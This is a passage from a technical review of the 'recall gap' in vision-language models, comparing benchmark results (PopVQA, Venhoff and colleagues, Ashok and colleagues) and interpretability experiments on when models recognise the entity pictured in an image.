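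Ashok and colleagues avoid this by using an uninformative image. But their textual answer is the most common output across four uninformative conditions, while their visual answer is a single output. Taking a vote tends to cancel out stray errors, so the textual score may be slightly too high. A black square or a field of random pixels is also an unusual input and may distract the model in ways that an ordinary photograph would not.

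Because Venhoff and colleagues take the textual score from the original backbone, the difference they measure is the sum of two parts:

A(backbone, text) − A(VLM, image) = [A(backbone, text) − A(VLM, text)] + [A(VLM, text) − A(VLM, image)]

The difference between a VLM's score from images and its original language model's score from text is the sum of two parts. The first is how much visual training changed the language model's ability to answer from text, and the second is the recall gap within the VLM. Venhoff and colleagues report the sum but not the VLM's own textual score, so a reader can't separate the two. In explaining one of their patching experiments, they acknowledge that training altered LLaVA's backbone. Their figure overstates the difficulty with images if training made the backbone forget facts, and understates it if training taught the backbone new ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores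 53 percent from images, while its text-only backbone scores 49 percent, which could mean that the VLM uses images very well or that its long multimodal training added knowledge.

The comparison may also pair some models with the wrong backbone. Venhoff and colleagues compare LLaVA-1.5-7B with Llama-2-7B-chat, but Ashok and colleagues list Vicuna-7B as the language model in the 7B LLaVA model they test. If LLaVA-1.5-7B is also built on Vicuna, part of its measured gap is a difference between two text-only models, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat.

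The text-only backbone is a sensible baseline for someone choosing between it and the VLM. The VLM's own textual score is a better baseline for tracing what happens to a fact inside the VLM, and it should ideally be measured both with and without an uninformative image.

### Clues in the picture

A picture can give away an answer without revealing who or what it shows, and the three tests do little about this. The athlete in a French national team shirt passes the recognition test, and the blank image can't reveal the shirt's effect because it has no shirt in it. A more direct control would show the model an unknown person in the same shirt. If the model still answered "French", the shirt alone would be enough to produce that answer.

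Results on PopVQA's paintings suggest that clues in an image can outweigh the recall gap. Among the paintings it could name, Qwen2-VL answered 44.5 percent of questions correctly from the image and 27.6 percent from the title. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to better-informed guesses. A painting's style presumably narrows down when and where it was painted, while a title like "Portrait of a Man" would not. Clues can also mislead a model. Cohen and colleagues give the example that a model might mistake a football fan for a player because he is wearing his team's shirt.

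If models read the brand names printed on logos, the gap for logos should be small. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, logos have the smallest gap of the four entity types, at 16.2 points, compared with 17.1 for paintings and more for celebrities and landmarks. But in the version of LLaVA-MORE-8B that uses the SigLIP vision encoder, logos have the largest gap, at 23.7 points. That version also recognised only 237 logos, against 364 for the version with the CLIP encoder, even though the names were there to read. Words printed in a picture evidently help these models less than the same words in the prompt. A cleaner comparison would separate logos that contain the name from those that don't.

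Pictures with several entities are less of a problem, because a model that focuses on the wrong one will usually give the wrong name and fail the recognition test. Pictures like the portrait of Louis Philippe remain a problem, because a model might name the sitter in response to one prompt and answer about the painting in response to the next.

### Errors in marking

Outdated reference answers affect both halves of a matched pair. If 5 percent of the reference answers are out of date and the models' knowledge is current, both accuracies fall by a twentieth. A gap of 18 points becomes 17.1 points, and the relative gap stays the same. A knowledge test removes the questions with outdated answers. Cohen and colleagues believe the problem affects only a small part of PopVQA.

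String matching can distort the results more. Ashok and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer or if the reference answer contains it. This accepts correct answers given in full sentences, but it also accepts fragments, such as "2" when the answer to a sum is 22. Exact matching wrongly rejects some correct answers, such as "in Peru" when the reference answer is "Peru".

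Exact matching lowers textual accuracy from 84.70 to 52.87 percent. Visual accuracy drops in roughly the same proportion, so the relative gap rises only from 50 to 55 percent, while the gap in points shrinks by about a third. The relative gap is therefore safer for comparing studies that mark answers differently, provided they applied the same tests.

### The entities that a recognition test discards

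Venhoff and colleagues score the recognition test by comparing the model's answer with a list of accepted names, which can reject entities the model did recognise. To see whether this distorted their results, they manually checked 100 of the examples rejected for Pixtral-12B, where the test excluded about 24 percent of examples. Some answers gave the right name in a different form, such as "6 Foto Art Festival" for FotoArtFestival. In others, the model mistook the entity for a similar one, such as the ship SS Monterey for the RMS Mauretania. Others were too broad, such as "Jackson County" for City Point, Wisconsin, and only a few were completely wrong.

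Venhoff and colleagues found no bias towards any subject area and concluded that the exclusions do no harm. Their audit is useful but doesn't establish that the exclusions are harmless. It gives no counts for the four types of error, and it describes mismatched names first as one of the two most frequent types and then as infrequent. It also covers only one model, which recognised about three-quarters of the entities, and weaker models may fail in other ways.

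Exclusions can also bias the gap even when they are spread evenly across subjects, because the entities that remain are the ones the model recognises most readily. If the model also recalls facts most readily from those pictures, the measured gap will be smaller than it would be for entities it recognises less readily. Some of the rejected answers also show why a single pass mark suits some questions better than others. A model that identifies City Point only as somewhere in Jackson County fails the test, but its answer is specific enough to establish which state the place is in.

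Each model also has its own set of questions. Venhoff and colleagues continue until each model has 1,000 valid questions, while Cohen and colleagues score each model on between 660 and 3,143 entities. The comparison between name and image still uses the same questions within each model, but a difference in the gap between models may partly reflect which entities each one could name.

### Whether naming measures recognition

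A model can recognise something without naming it. Chung and Yu (2023), in *VLIS*, tested LLaVA on 80 of the world's most popular landmarks. They showed it a Wikipedia picture of each with the prompt "What is this?" and searched up to 100 tokens of output for the name or a known alternative. LLaVA gave the correct name for only 16 percent. It described the Sagrada Familia, for instance, as a large cathedral that was probably a famous landmark in the city.

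Chung and Yu then combined LLaVA with a separate text-only language model. At each step, their method raises the probability of words that LLaVA finds more likely with the photograph than with a black or white image. Leaving out a smoothing factor and a filter for unlikely words, the score of a possible next token is:

score = p(text-only model) × p(LLaVA, photograph) / p(LLaVA, blank images)

With this method, the share of landmarks named correctly rose to 41 percent. The proportion of attempted names that were right also rose, from 48 to 70 percent, so more guessing doesn't explain the improvement. Chung and Yu conclude that LLaVA has learned the names of about half the landmarks but tends not to output them.

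That conclusion is a little too strong. The text-only model supplies information about which landmarks exist and how their names continue, so LLaVA may only have had to favour the right candidate over the others, which is a weaker form of recognition than producing the name unaided. The prompt also matters, because "a cathedral" is a fair answer to "What is this?" but a poor one to a request to identify the subject by name. The recognition tests for matched pairs use more explicit prompts, so they probably miss fewer names, though the study suggests they still miss some.

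The outcome can also vary between attempts. In a second experiment, Min and colleagues sampled eight answers to each naming question and selected the questions that a model got right between one and seven times. A single attempt at one of these questions may count the entity as one the model can name or as one it can't. Always taking the model's most probable output, as Ashok and colleagues do, makes the result repeatable but doesn't show how close the model was to answering differently.

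Min and colleagues also took reasoning that had led a model to a wrong name and inserted a distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter, just before the first wrong guess. This raised the rate of correct names by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while inserting a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. The result suggests that many failures to name an entity happen because the model overlooks a detail, not because it doesn't know the entity. But Min and colleagues used only details from which another language model could identify the entity without seeing the picture, so the model being tested may have relied partly on the inserted words to identify it.

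Vo and colleagues found open answers hard to mark, so they instead ask whether the picture shows the named entity, then repeat the question with three wrong names of the same type. The model must say yes to the correct name and no to the other three, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16. This test catches entities that a model recognises but doesn't name in an open answer. It is also easier to pass when the model can identify the entity only roughly, because the wrong names are drawn at random and will seldom belong to close lookalikes.

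Refusals would be a problem for any of these methods. If a developer trained a model not to identify people from photographs, researchers using a naming prompt would count its refusals as failures of recognition. The celebrities, who make up most of PopVQA, would largely drop out, and the recall gap would be measured mainly on logos, landmarks and paintings. Results from a model that refused only sometimes would be harder to interpret. It might name an actor but decline to say whom he married, and that refusal would look like a failure of recall. Researchers can guard against both errors by recording refusals separately from wrong answers and reporting results for people separately from results for places and things.

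## How large the recall gap is

Published results range from no loss to a loss of about half of what a model can recall by name. The best-documented case is LLaVA-1.5-7B. On PopVQA, Cohen and colleagues found that it answered 45.3 percent of questions correctly from the name and 27.6 percent from the image, a recall gap of 17.7 percentage points. Their abstract calls this an accuracy drop of 18 percent, which is easy to misread as a relative drop. The relative drop is 39 percent.

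For the same model, Venhoff and colleagues report 30 percent from text and 19 percent from images. The gap of 11 points is a relative loss of 37 percent, very close to the PopVQA figure. The two benchmarks use different entities and questions and take the text score from different models, so some of this agreement may be coincidence. But the relative losses for LLaVA-MORE-8B are also similar, at 43.9 percent on Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark and 43 or 47 percent on PopVQA, depending on the vision encoder. A loss of around two-fifths is a fair estimate for LLaVA models with seven or eight billion parameters.

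### Large losses in LLaVA, smaller ones elsewhere

Other models lose much less in Venhoff and colleagues' tests of 14 models. The scores below are for direct answers, and several change when the models are prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Text baseline (%) | From the image (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 18 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 41 | 24 | 17 | 41.5 |
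| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 11 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 16 | 36.4 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 12 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36 | 31 | 5 | 13.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75 | 71 | 4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 66 | 63 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
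| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | −4 | −8.2 |

Venhoff and colleagues' main result is that 11 of the 14 models fall below their text baseline. That count doesn't distinguish a loss of 4.5 percent from one of 43.9 percent. The four LLaVA models all lose more than 36 percent, while no other model loses more than 18 percent. The median loss is about 9 percent.

Some of the smallest gaps may be noise. For a gap g measured on n questions, the margin of error depends on d, the share of questions with a correct answer in only one of the two versions:

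95 percent margin ≈ 1.96 × √((d − g²) / n)

If d were 20 percent, the margin on 1,000 questions would be about 2.8 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 2-point gap would then be indistinguishable from zero, and Gemini-2.0-Flash's 3-point gap would barely exceed the margin.

Model size alone doesn't explain which models have the largest gap. In this benchmark, the relative gap is the same for LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and it is larger for Pixtral at 124 billion than at 12 billion. Qwen2.5-VL is the only family in which the larger model has a smaller relative gap. On PopVQA, LLaVA-1.6-34B scores 65.6 percent by name and 53.4 percent by image, a relative gap of 18 percent, which is less than half that of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Cohen and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the model's greater depth, but the two models also differ in version and backbone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect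 of depth.

Differences in training are the other possible explanation. Qwen2-VL has the smallest gap on PopVQA, with accuracy of 47.6 percent by name and 43.3 percent by image, a relative drop of 9 percent. Cohen and colleagues point to newer training methods, which update the vision encoder as well as the rest of the model. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL does well because its developers trained it on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data. Both explanations fit the table, where the models with the lightest visual training have the largest gaps. But neither study compares two models that differ only in training, so these remain hypotheses.

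### How the mix of entities changes the result

PopVQA's overall figures combine four types of entity, and the models' performance differs quite a lot between types. The table gives accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points. A negative gap means the model did better with the image.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-MORE-8B (CLIP) | LLaVA-MORE-8B (SigLIP) | LLaVA-1.6-34B | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
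| Entities named | 925 | 844 | 660 | 1,286 | 3,143 |
| Accuracy by name | 45.3 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 65.6 | 47.6 |
| Accuracy by image | 27.6 | 21.6 | 20.1 | 53.4 | 43.3 |
| **Published gap** | 17.7 | 16.3 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| Gap on logos | 16.2 | 13.6 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Gap on celebrities | 20.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Gap on landmarks | 22.2 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Gap on paintings | 17.1 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 2.0 | −16.8 |
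| Gap recomputed from the four types | 18.6 | 16.1 | 18.2 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| **Gap at PopVQA's original mix** | 19.9 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 6.0 |

Qwen2-VL's overall gap of 4.3 points combines such different results that it describes none of them well, and it understates the model's problem with faces. The model loses 12.5 points on celebrities, or 23 percent of what it can recall about them by name, and almost nothing on landmarks. On paintings, it scores 16.8 points higher with the picture. Without the paintings, its overall gap would be about 7 points and its relative gap about 14 percent.

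The entity type with the largest recall gap varies by model. It is landmarks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in LLaVA-MORE-8B with the CLIP encoder, logos in LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP, and celebrities in the other two models. Cohen and colleagues see no general link between entity type and gap size, except that the gap on paintings is often small. Some of these differences are based on few entities. For example, the celebrity gap in the CLIP version comes from only 128 people.

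The recognition test gives logos about ten times their original weight in LLaVA-1.5-7B's score. To undo this, multiply the gap for each type by that type's share of the full dataset:

0.636 × 20.1 + 0.180 × 22.2 + 0.146 × 17.1 + 0.038 × 16.2 = 19.9 points

The published gap is 17.7 points, and the change of mix accounts for only part of the difference. Averaging the four types in proportion to the entities the model named should reproduce the published figure, but it gives 18.6. The image scores match, but the textual scores average 46.3 percent rather than the published 45.3, so one of the paper's textual figures is probably slightly wrong. The change of mix therefore adds about 1.3 points. The relative gap stays at about 40 percent.

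The same calculation matters more for comparisons between models. It lowers the gap for both versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B by about 2.5 points and raises it for LLaVA-1.6-34B and Qwen2-VL by about 2 points. LLaVA-1.6-34B then has a larger gap in points than LLaVA-MORE-8B with the CLIP encoder, but its relative gap is still smaller (21 percent compared with 36 percent).

Reweighting can't restore the celebrities a model failed to name. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 294 and Qwen2-VL named 1,240. The additional celebrities Qwen2-VL named are presumably less famous, and models probably recall fewer facts about them. This may be why Qwen2-VL, a newer model, scores barely higher than LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions that give the name. Comparing the two models on the celebrities both named would remove the problem, but the published results don't include that comparison.

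Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the gaps could be due to chance, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between each entity's two scores lean consistently in one direction. All five overall gaps are statistically significant, with p-values of 4 × 10⁻²⁹ or smaller, but LLaVA-1.6-34B's gap on paintings is not (p = 0.31). Qwen2-VL's p-value for paintings is 1.00 even though the difference is large, which suggests that the test was one-sided and could detect only lower scores with images.

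### A reported loss of more than half

Ashok and colleagues reported the largest losses. They tested seven models from three families: LLaVA, InstructBLIP (which leaves its backbone's weights unchanged), and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On average, the models answered 84.70 percent of questions correctly when given the entity's name and 42.05 percent when given its image, a difference of 42.65 points and a relative gap of 50.4 percent.

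The paper instead reports a decline of 58.95 percent, which doesn't follow from those averages. The caption to its main chart gives the decline with textual references as 15.3 percent, which is 100 minus 84.70. The models had answered all of these questions correctly in the knowledge test, so the caption appears to measure both declines from a perfect score. By that method, the decline with images should be 100 minus 42.05, or 57.95 percent. The published figure is exactly one point higher, probably by mistake. The 50.4 percent decline better shows how much recall falls when an image replaces the name, because it is measured against the textual score.

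The loss is larger on BLEU, which measures how much the response and the reference answer overlap in short word sequences. BLEU falls from 55.93 to 21.92, a drop of 61 percent.

The averages also include the MNIST arithmetic task, which has by far the widest gap. The models complete 98.66 percent of the sums correctly when the digit is in the text and 31.28 percent when it is in the picture, a relative loss of 68 percent. They had correctly named all these digits in the recognition test. If they also read them correctly when asked for the sum, they have trouble using what they recognise, and this problem extends beyond recalling stored facts.

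Without MNIST, accuracy on everyday objects, foods and landmarks is about 80 percent by name and 46 percent by image. The relative gap is then 42 to 44 percent, depending on whether items, datasets or combinations of model and dataset are weighted equally. This is much closer to the LLaVA results on the other two benchmarks. One of the paper's strongest claims, that accuracy consistently falls by over 50 percent, therefore can't hold as a relative decline for the factual questions as a group. The claim fits these results better if Ashok and colleagues measured that decline, too, from 100 percent.

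### Dividing errors by cause

A recall gap doesn't show how many of a model's errors are failures of recall. Two 2026 studies assigned each error to a cause, and they reached quite different conclusions about which cause matters most.

For each question, Vo and colleagues first give the model their yes-or-no recognition test. If the model passes, they ask the factual question about the image and have a language model judge the answer against the reference. If the answer is wrong, they ask again with the image still present and the entity named in the question. A correct answer this time means that the model had the fact but didn't recall it from the image alone, which they call an "unrecallable fact". They count a second wrong answer as an "unknown fact".

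The tests covered Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 questions about plants and animals from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. The table gives the range across the four models as a percentage of all questions.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
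| Entity recognised, wrong with and without the name | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |
| Entity recognised, wrong from the image, right with the name | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Entity recognised, right from the image | at most 34.9 | at most 20.8 |

Missing facts are usually the largest category of error. On PopVQA, the failures that matched pairs are designed to find account for between a fifth and a third of all errors. A model could in principle correct these without learning anything new.

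Min and colleagues call recognition the bottleneck because misidentified entities caused an average of 76.3 percent of all errors on ViQuAE and naming the entity corrected 84.9 percent of those errors. The other 23.7 percent of all errors came after correct recognition and include missing facts and faulty reasoning as well as failures of recall. The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B with up to 4,096 tokens of written reasoning per question, and GPT-6 Luna classified the errors.

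Qwen3.5-9B answers 55.9 percent of the ViQuAE questions correctly. If its share of errors that follow correct recognition is average, such errors affect only about 10 percent of all questions. The model would also miss some of those questions when given the entity's name instead of its image, which leaves little room for a recall gap like the one found in LLaVA.

The two studies disagree partly because they define recognition differently. Vo and colleagues count a rough identification as recognition. In one of their examples, a model agrees that a picture shows a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but then says it comes from the east coast of North America. The model may have recognized the species and failed to recall its range, or it may have seen only that this was some kind of tussock moth and accepted the name because it was offered nothing closer. Min and colleagues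 look at the identity the model settles on in its reasoning, so they would count confusing two similar moths as a failure of recognition.

The questions also differ in difficulty. Min and colleagues' models probably know most of the answers to ViQuAE's trivia questions, since they usually answer correctly when given names, whereas PopVQA includes many facts that models of this size may never have learned. Vo and colleagues' white-image filter also leaves them with harder questions.

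A third difference is that the models reason in writing. Once a model has written "this is the Forbidden City", the name is in its own text, and recalling a fact about the palace becomes much like answering a question that names it. This can avoid the failure that a recall gap measures, but it can't help if the name is wrong, as in another of Vo and colleagues' examples, where the model placed Shenyang's Mukden Palace in Beijing. One would therefore expect a high share of recognition errors from models that reason in writing, even if the same models had a large recall gap when answering directly.

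ViQuAE scores are also harder to interpret because a model can sometimes answer without identifying the entity. When Min and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to name the entities in ViQuAE's test images, it was right 41.6 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent on the factual questions. The model therefore answered at least 14 percent of the questions correctly even though it couldn't name the entity when asked. Clues in the wording probably explain many of these answers. On SimpleVQA, another set of factual questions about images, the two scores are nearly equal, at 44.6 percent for naming and 43.8 percent for facts.

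The paired accuracies in this section compare answers to the same questions when the entity is named and when it is pictured. They all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models. Min and colleagues tested four models from 2026, but they report shares of errors, not paired accuracies.

### The same model on different benchmarks

Gemma-3-12B loses nothing in Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark. Vo and colleagues' results make it look much worse. No model in their study answered more than 34.9 percent of the PopVQA questions correctly from the image after recognising the entity, and each recovered at least 14.4 percent once the question named it. The share of known facts that a model fails to recall from the image is therefore at least:

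14.4 / (14.4 + 34.9) = 29 percent

This minimum applies to all four models. Venhoff and colleagues also tested three of them and found relative gaps of 0 percent for Gemma-3-12B, 6.7 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 13.9 percent for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B.

Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. Vo and colleagues count only the facts that a model loses when it has to rely on the image. A recall gap also subtracts the questions that the model gets right from the image but wrong from the name. Suppose Gemma-3-12B answered 400 of 1,000 questions correctly by name, failed on 120 of those from the image, and got 120 others right only from the image. It would have lost 30 percent of the facts it could recall by name, but its recall gap would be zero. Some of the gains would come from visible clues and some from ordinary variation between two attempts at a hard question.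 That variation also produces some of the apparent losses.

A gap of zero doesn't show that a model recalls the same facts from images as from names. To establish that, researchers would need to publish how many questions the model gets right in both versions, only with the image, only with the name, and in neither. They would also need to repeat each question that uses a name to see how often the answer changes when nothing important has changed.

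GPT-4o's results are harder to explain. Venhoff and colleagues report that it scored 77 percent by name and 73 percent by image, whereas Ashok and colleagues include it among the models whose accuracy fell by over half. The knowledge test can't explain so large a difference. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o answered 730 correctly from the image and missed 230 by name. Even if all 230 were among the 730, it would still have answered 500 correctly both ways, so it would have lost at most 270 of the 770 facts it could recall by name, or 35 percent. Ashok and colleagues' average for GPT-4o includes MNIST, which probably explains part of the remaining difference. Their questions are also about kinds of thing, and "the object in the image" may be a less natural way to ask about snakes in general than about one particular building. Neither explanation has been tested.

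Nikankin and colleagues give another reason to suspect that Gemma-3-12B does have a gap. They report that models do worse on image versions of tasks even when the language decoder was trained on images and text together from the start, as in Gemma. Unconfirmed figures for their factual recall task put Gemma-3-12B at 80.7 percent by name and 66.5 percent by image, a relative gap of about 18 percent. The same unconfirmed figures give Pixtral-12B a relative gap of about 46 percent, compared with 12 percent in Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark.

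If those figures are right, failures of recognition could explain all of Gemma-3-12B's loss of accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues don't remove individual entities that a model fails to name. Suppose the model did equally well by name and by image whenever it recognised the entity, and guessed the sport, instrument or country correctly 40 percent of the time when it didn't. It would then score 66.5 percent overall if it failed to recognise about 35 percent of the entities. If it never guessed correctly, failing to recognise 18 percent would be enough.

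For recognition failures alone to explain a 46 percent loss on Nikankin and colleagues' set, Pixtral-12B would have to fail to recognize at least 46 percent of the entities, and more if it sometimes guessed correctly. Venhoff and colleagues' recognition test excluded only about 24 percent of examples for this model, but their entities were Wikipedia subjects such as ships and hotels, while Nikankin and colleagues' set includes many athletes and musicians. Pixtral-12B may be worse at recognizing faces. The choice of text baseline is a less likely explanation for the difference. Venhoff and colleagues compare Pixtral-12B with its original language-model backbone, which scores 41 percent. For Pixtral-12B's 36 percent from images to be a 46 percent loss, it would have to score about 67 percent when given names, far above the backbone's score.

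## When the model works out which entity is in the image

According to the two-hop account, a VLM recalls fewer facts about an entity from a photograph than from its name because it recognises the entity in the photograph too late. To test this, researchers need to know when recognition happens, and the answer depends on which tokens they examine. For example, the image tokens may hold enough information to identify Robin Williams at a layer where the question tokens still hold none. Cohen and colleagues intervene on the image tokens and on the attention they receive, while Venhoff and colleagues read the question tokens.

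Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B and repeated two of them on both versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B. All three models have 32 layers. In every experiment, they prompted the model to name the subject of a picture, using only pictures whose subjects it names correctly without intervention.

### Swapping one entity for another

The first experiment combines two runs of the same model:

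1. The model processes a picture of one entity, such as the Spotify logo, and the researchers store the states of all the image tokens at a chosen layer.
2. The model processes a picture of another entity, such as LeBron James. At the same layer, the researchers overwrite its image-token states with the stored ones.
3. The model finishes the second run, and the researchers record which entity it names.

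They repeat the swap for every layer. With a swap at layer 14, the question tokens read from a picture of LeBron James in the earlier layers and from the Spotify logo in the later ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "Spotify". For swaps at any layer up to 14, the model named the swapped-in entity in 100 percent of cases, whether or not the two entities were of the same type.

When the swap is made at a later layer, the model names the original entity more often than the swapped-in one. This starts at about layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with the SigLIP encoder, layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 24 in LLaVA-MORE with the CLIP encoder. The change is sudden in LLaVA-1.5-7B and gradual in LLaVA-MORE with CLIP. Swaps after layer 25 have little effect in any of the three models.

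This crossover shows when the question tokens have received the information they need from the image, so it is only an upper limit on when recognition happens. A swap at layer 1 makes the model answer "Spotify" whether or not recognition has happened by then, because the whole logo is available from that layer on. The experiment also can't rule out that the question tokens contain information about LeBron James before layer 14, since information about Spotify may later overwrite it. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider two possibilities. The model may identify the entity just after the middle layers and use the remaining layers to recall facts, or identification and recall may overlap across many layers, with later information having more influence.

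The crossovers also help test whether the model loses facts because it runs out of layers. Both versions of LLaVA-MORE use the same language model, but the SigLIP version finishes processing the image about seven layers earlier. If the number of remaining layers were the main problem, this version should lose fewer facts, but its relative gap is slightly larger, at 47 percent compared with 43 percent. The four-point difference means little because the two versions were scored on different sets of entities, but the extra layers brought no visible benefit.

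### Freezing the image tokens

The second experiment tests whether the backbone needs to process the image tokens at all. Cohen and colleagues freeze the image-token states by copying them unchanged from one layer into every later layer up to layer 20. The question tokens can still attend to the image, but its states are the same at each of these layers. When freezing starts at layer 0, the copied states are the projection layer's output.

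Even then, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP named almost half of the entities, and the version with CLIP named over 30 percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed 4 to 10 more layers of processing to match them, and did so only when freezing started at layer 13. In general, the models could name more entities when freezing started later.

The results probably understate how many entities are identifiable from the unprocessed image tokens. Middle layers normally receive image tokens that earlier layers have updated, so they may fail to use frozen tokens even if those contain the entity's identity. The opposite error is possible for the CLIP version, which uses the image until about layer 24. Freezing stops at layer 20, so a few layers of renewed processing may have improved its results.

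A more basic limit of freezing is that it stops only the processing of the image tokens. The question tokens still go through every layer, and the model could use them to identify the entity from unprocessed visual features as late as layer 20. If an entity survives freezing from layer 0, the vision encoder extracted enough information to identify it, but the model may still have recognised it much later.

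Other methods also find meaningful content in the image tokens from the start. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image-token states with the states of words inside about three million captions. They then asked GPT-5 whether any of the five closest words fitted that part of the picture. Across 15 VLMs and all the layers they studied, at least one word fitted for 68 percent of image tokens, compared with 24 percent for the logit lens, an older method that converts a hidden state directly into scores for the next word. Studies that rely on the logit lens may therefore place recognition at too late a layer. However, a fitting word can be very general. One patch of a tall building matched "stories", which describes the building without identifying it.

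The timing also varies between objects, so a single recognition layer for a whole model is at best an average. In one example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the logit lens decodes "hat" and "bowl" in the earliest layers, but tokens from a plate decode to "plate" only from the middle layers onward.

A related experiment on PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer VLM, is harder to interpret. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied image-token states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and found that the model's predictions hardly changed. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical, was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They conclude that the backbone does little to transform the image tokens. But the intervention would also have little effect if the model had already taken most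 of the information it needed from the image tokens by layer 15, and copying the early states into the middle layers caused a larger change (0.89). The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text tokens include the position from which the model predicts its answer. The study is small and tested the model on counting objects in a picture, so it provides little evidence about how the model recognises a particular entity.

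### Blocking attention to the image

In the third experiment, which uses only LLaVA-1.5-7B, Cohen and colleagues stop the question tokens and the generated words from attending to the image tokens. They block this attention in a growing number of layers, either from the top layer down or from the bottom layer up.

Blocking the top third of the layers had little effect, but blocking the top half left the model unable to name entities. The sharp change came between layers 15 and 20, which agrees with the crossover at layer 20 in the swapping experiment. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) also found that middle layers carry most of the information from image to text in LLaVA-1.5 and another VLM, InternVL2.

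*Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (2024) places much of the transfer earlier. A model scored 1,872 with image tokens in only the first 16 layers and 971 with no image. This seems to conflict with Cohen and colleagues' finding that blocking the top half of the layers caused a loss of naming. One explanation is that the general content of a picture reaches the text by layer 16, while the details that identify a particular person arrive a little later. The two studies used different tasks, though, so the comparison is loose.

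Blocking from the bottom caused a gradual loss that began in the first layers. The model still named LeBron James and gave his date of birth when the block extended to layer 10, but by layer 19 it described a man in a yellow shirt and a red hat holding a basketball. In another example, the model named Donald Trump with the first four layers blocked, but described a man in a suit and tie at a microphone once the fifth was blocked too.

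Despite this result, the swapping experiment suggests that the model doesn't start identifying people in its early layers. In that experiment, the question tokens read from the wrong picture for the first 13 layers, and the model still named the swapped-in entity every time. Since a missing picture does harm in these layers but a wrong one doesn't, what the model needs from them can't be specific to the entity. It can't be specific to the type of entity either, because swaps between people and logos worked just as well. Perhaps early attention does some general preparation for which any picture will do. Or blocking may itself be disruptive, because attention that would have gone to hundreds of image tokens has to go to the few remaining ones.

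### From naming an entity to recalling a fact

These experiments test only naming, but the results for the image tokens should also apply to factual questions in LLaVA-type models. In these models the image comes before the question, so what the image tokens encode depends only on the image, as *Encoded but Unused* points out. The image tokens for a photograph of Robin Williams go through the same states whether the user asks for his name or his wife's.

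When the question tokens read from the image, and what they take from it, may depend on the question. To answer a naming question, the model only has to produce the name by the last layer, so it doesn't need the identity early. A question about a spouse might draw on the image sooner. Researchers could check this by swapping the image tokens of two married actors and asking who the subject's spouse is. The layer at which the answer switches from one spouse to the other would show when the identity stops affecting recall, which is closer to what the two-hop account is about.

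### Reading the entity from the question tokens

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of the question tokens encode the entity's identity. They gave five VLMs 2,500 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, each with a factual question about the class. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states of the question tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the class from the average. They trained each probe on 20 percent of the examples, about ten per class, and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

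In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that these two models form a usable representation of the entity in time for the early MLP layers, while the LLaVA models form one too late.

The same division appears in their recall gaps, which are large in the three LLaVA models and small or absent in the other two. But with only five models, timing is hard to separate from the LLaVA models' other differences, including their much lighter visual training.

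The probes also had to distinguish only 50 kinds of thing, such as snakes, which is easier than identifying a particular hotel or ship, as the recall benchmark requires. High accuracy in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B shows that information about the kind of object has reached the question tokens, but the specific identity might still arrive in a later layer. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

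### Whether the question gives the class away

GPT-4.1 was given the class when it wrote the questions, and the probes read the tokens of those questions. A question about venom, for example, would suggest a snake even without the picture. High accuracy in the first layer could therefore come from the wording alone.

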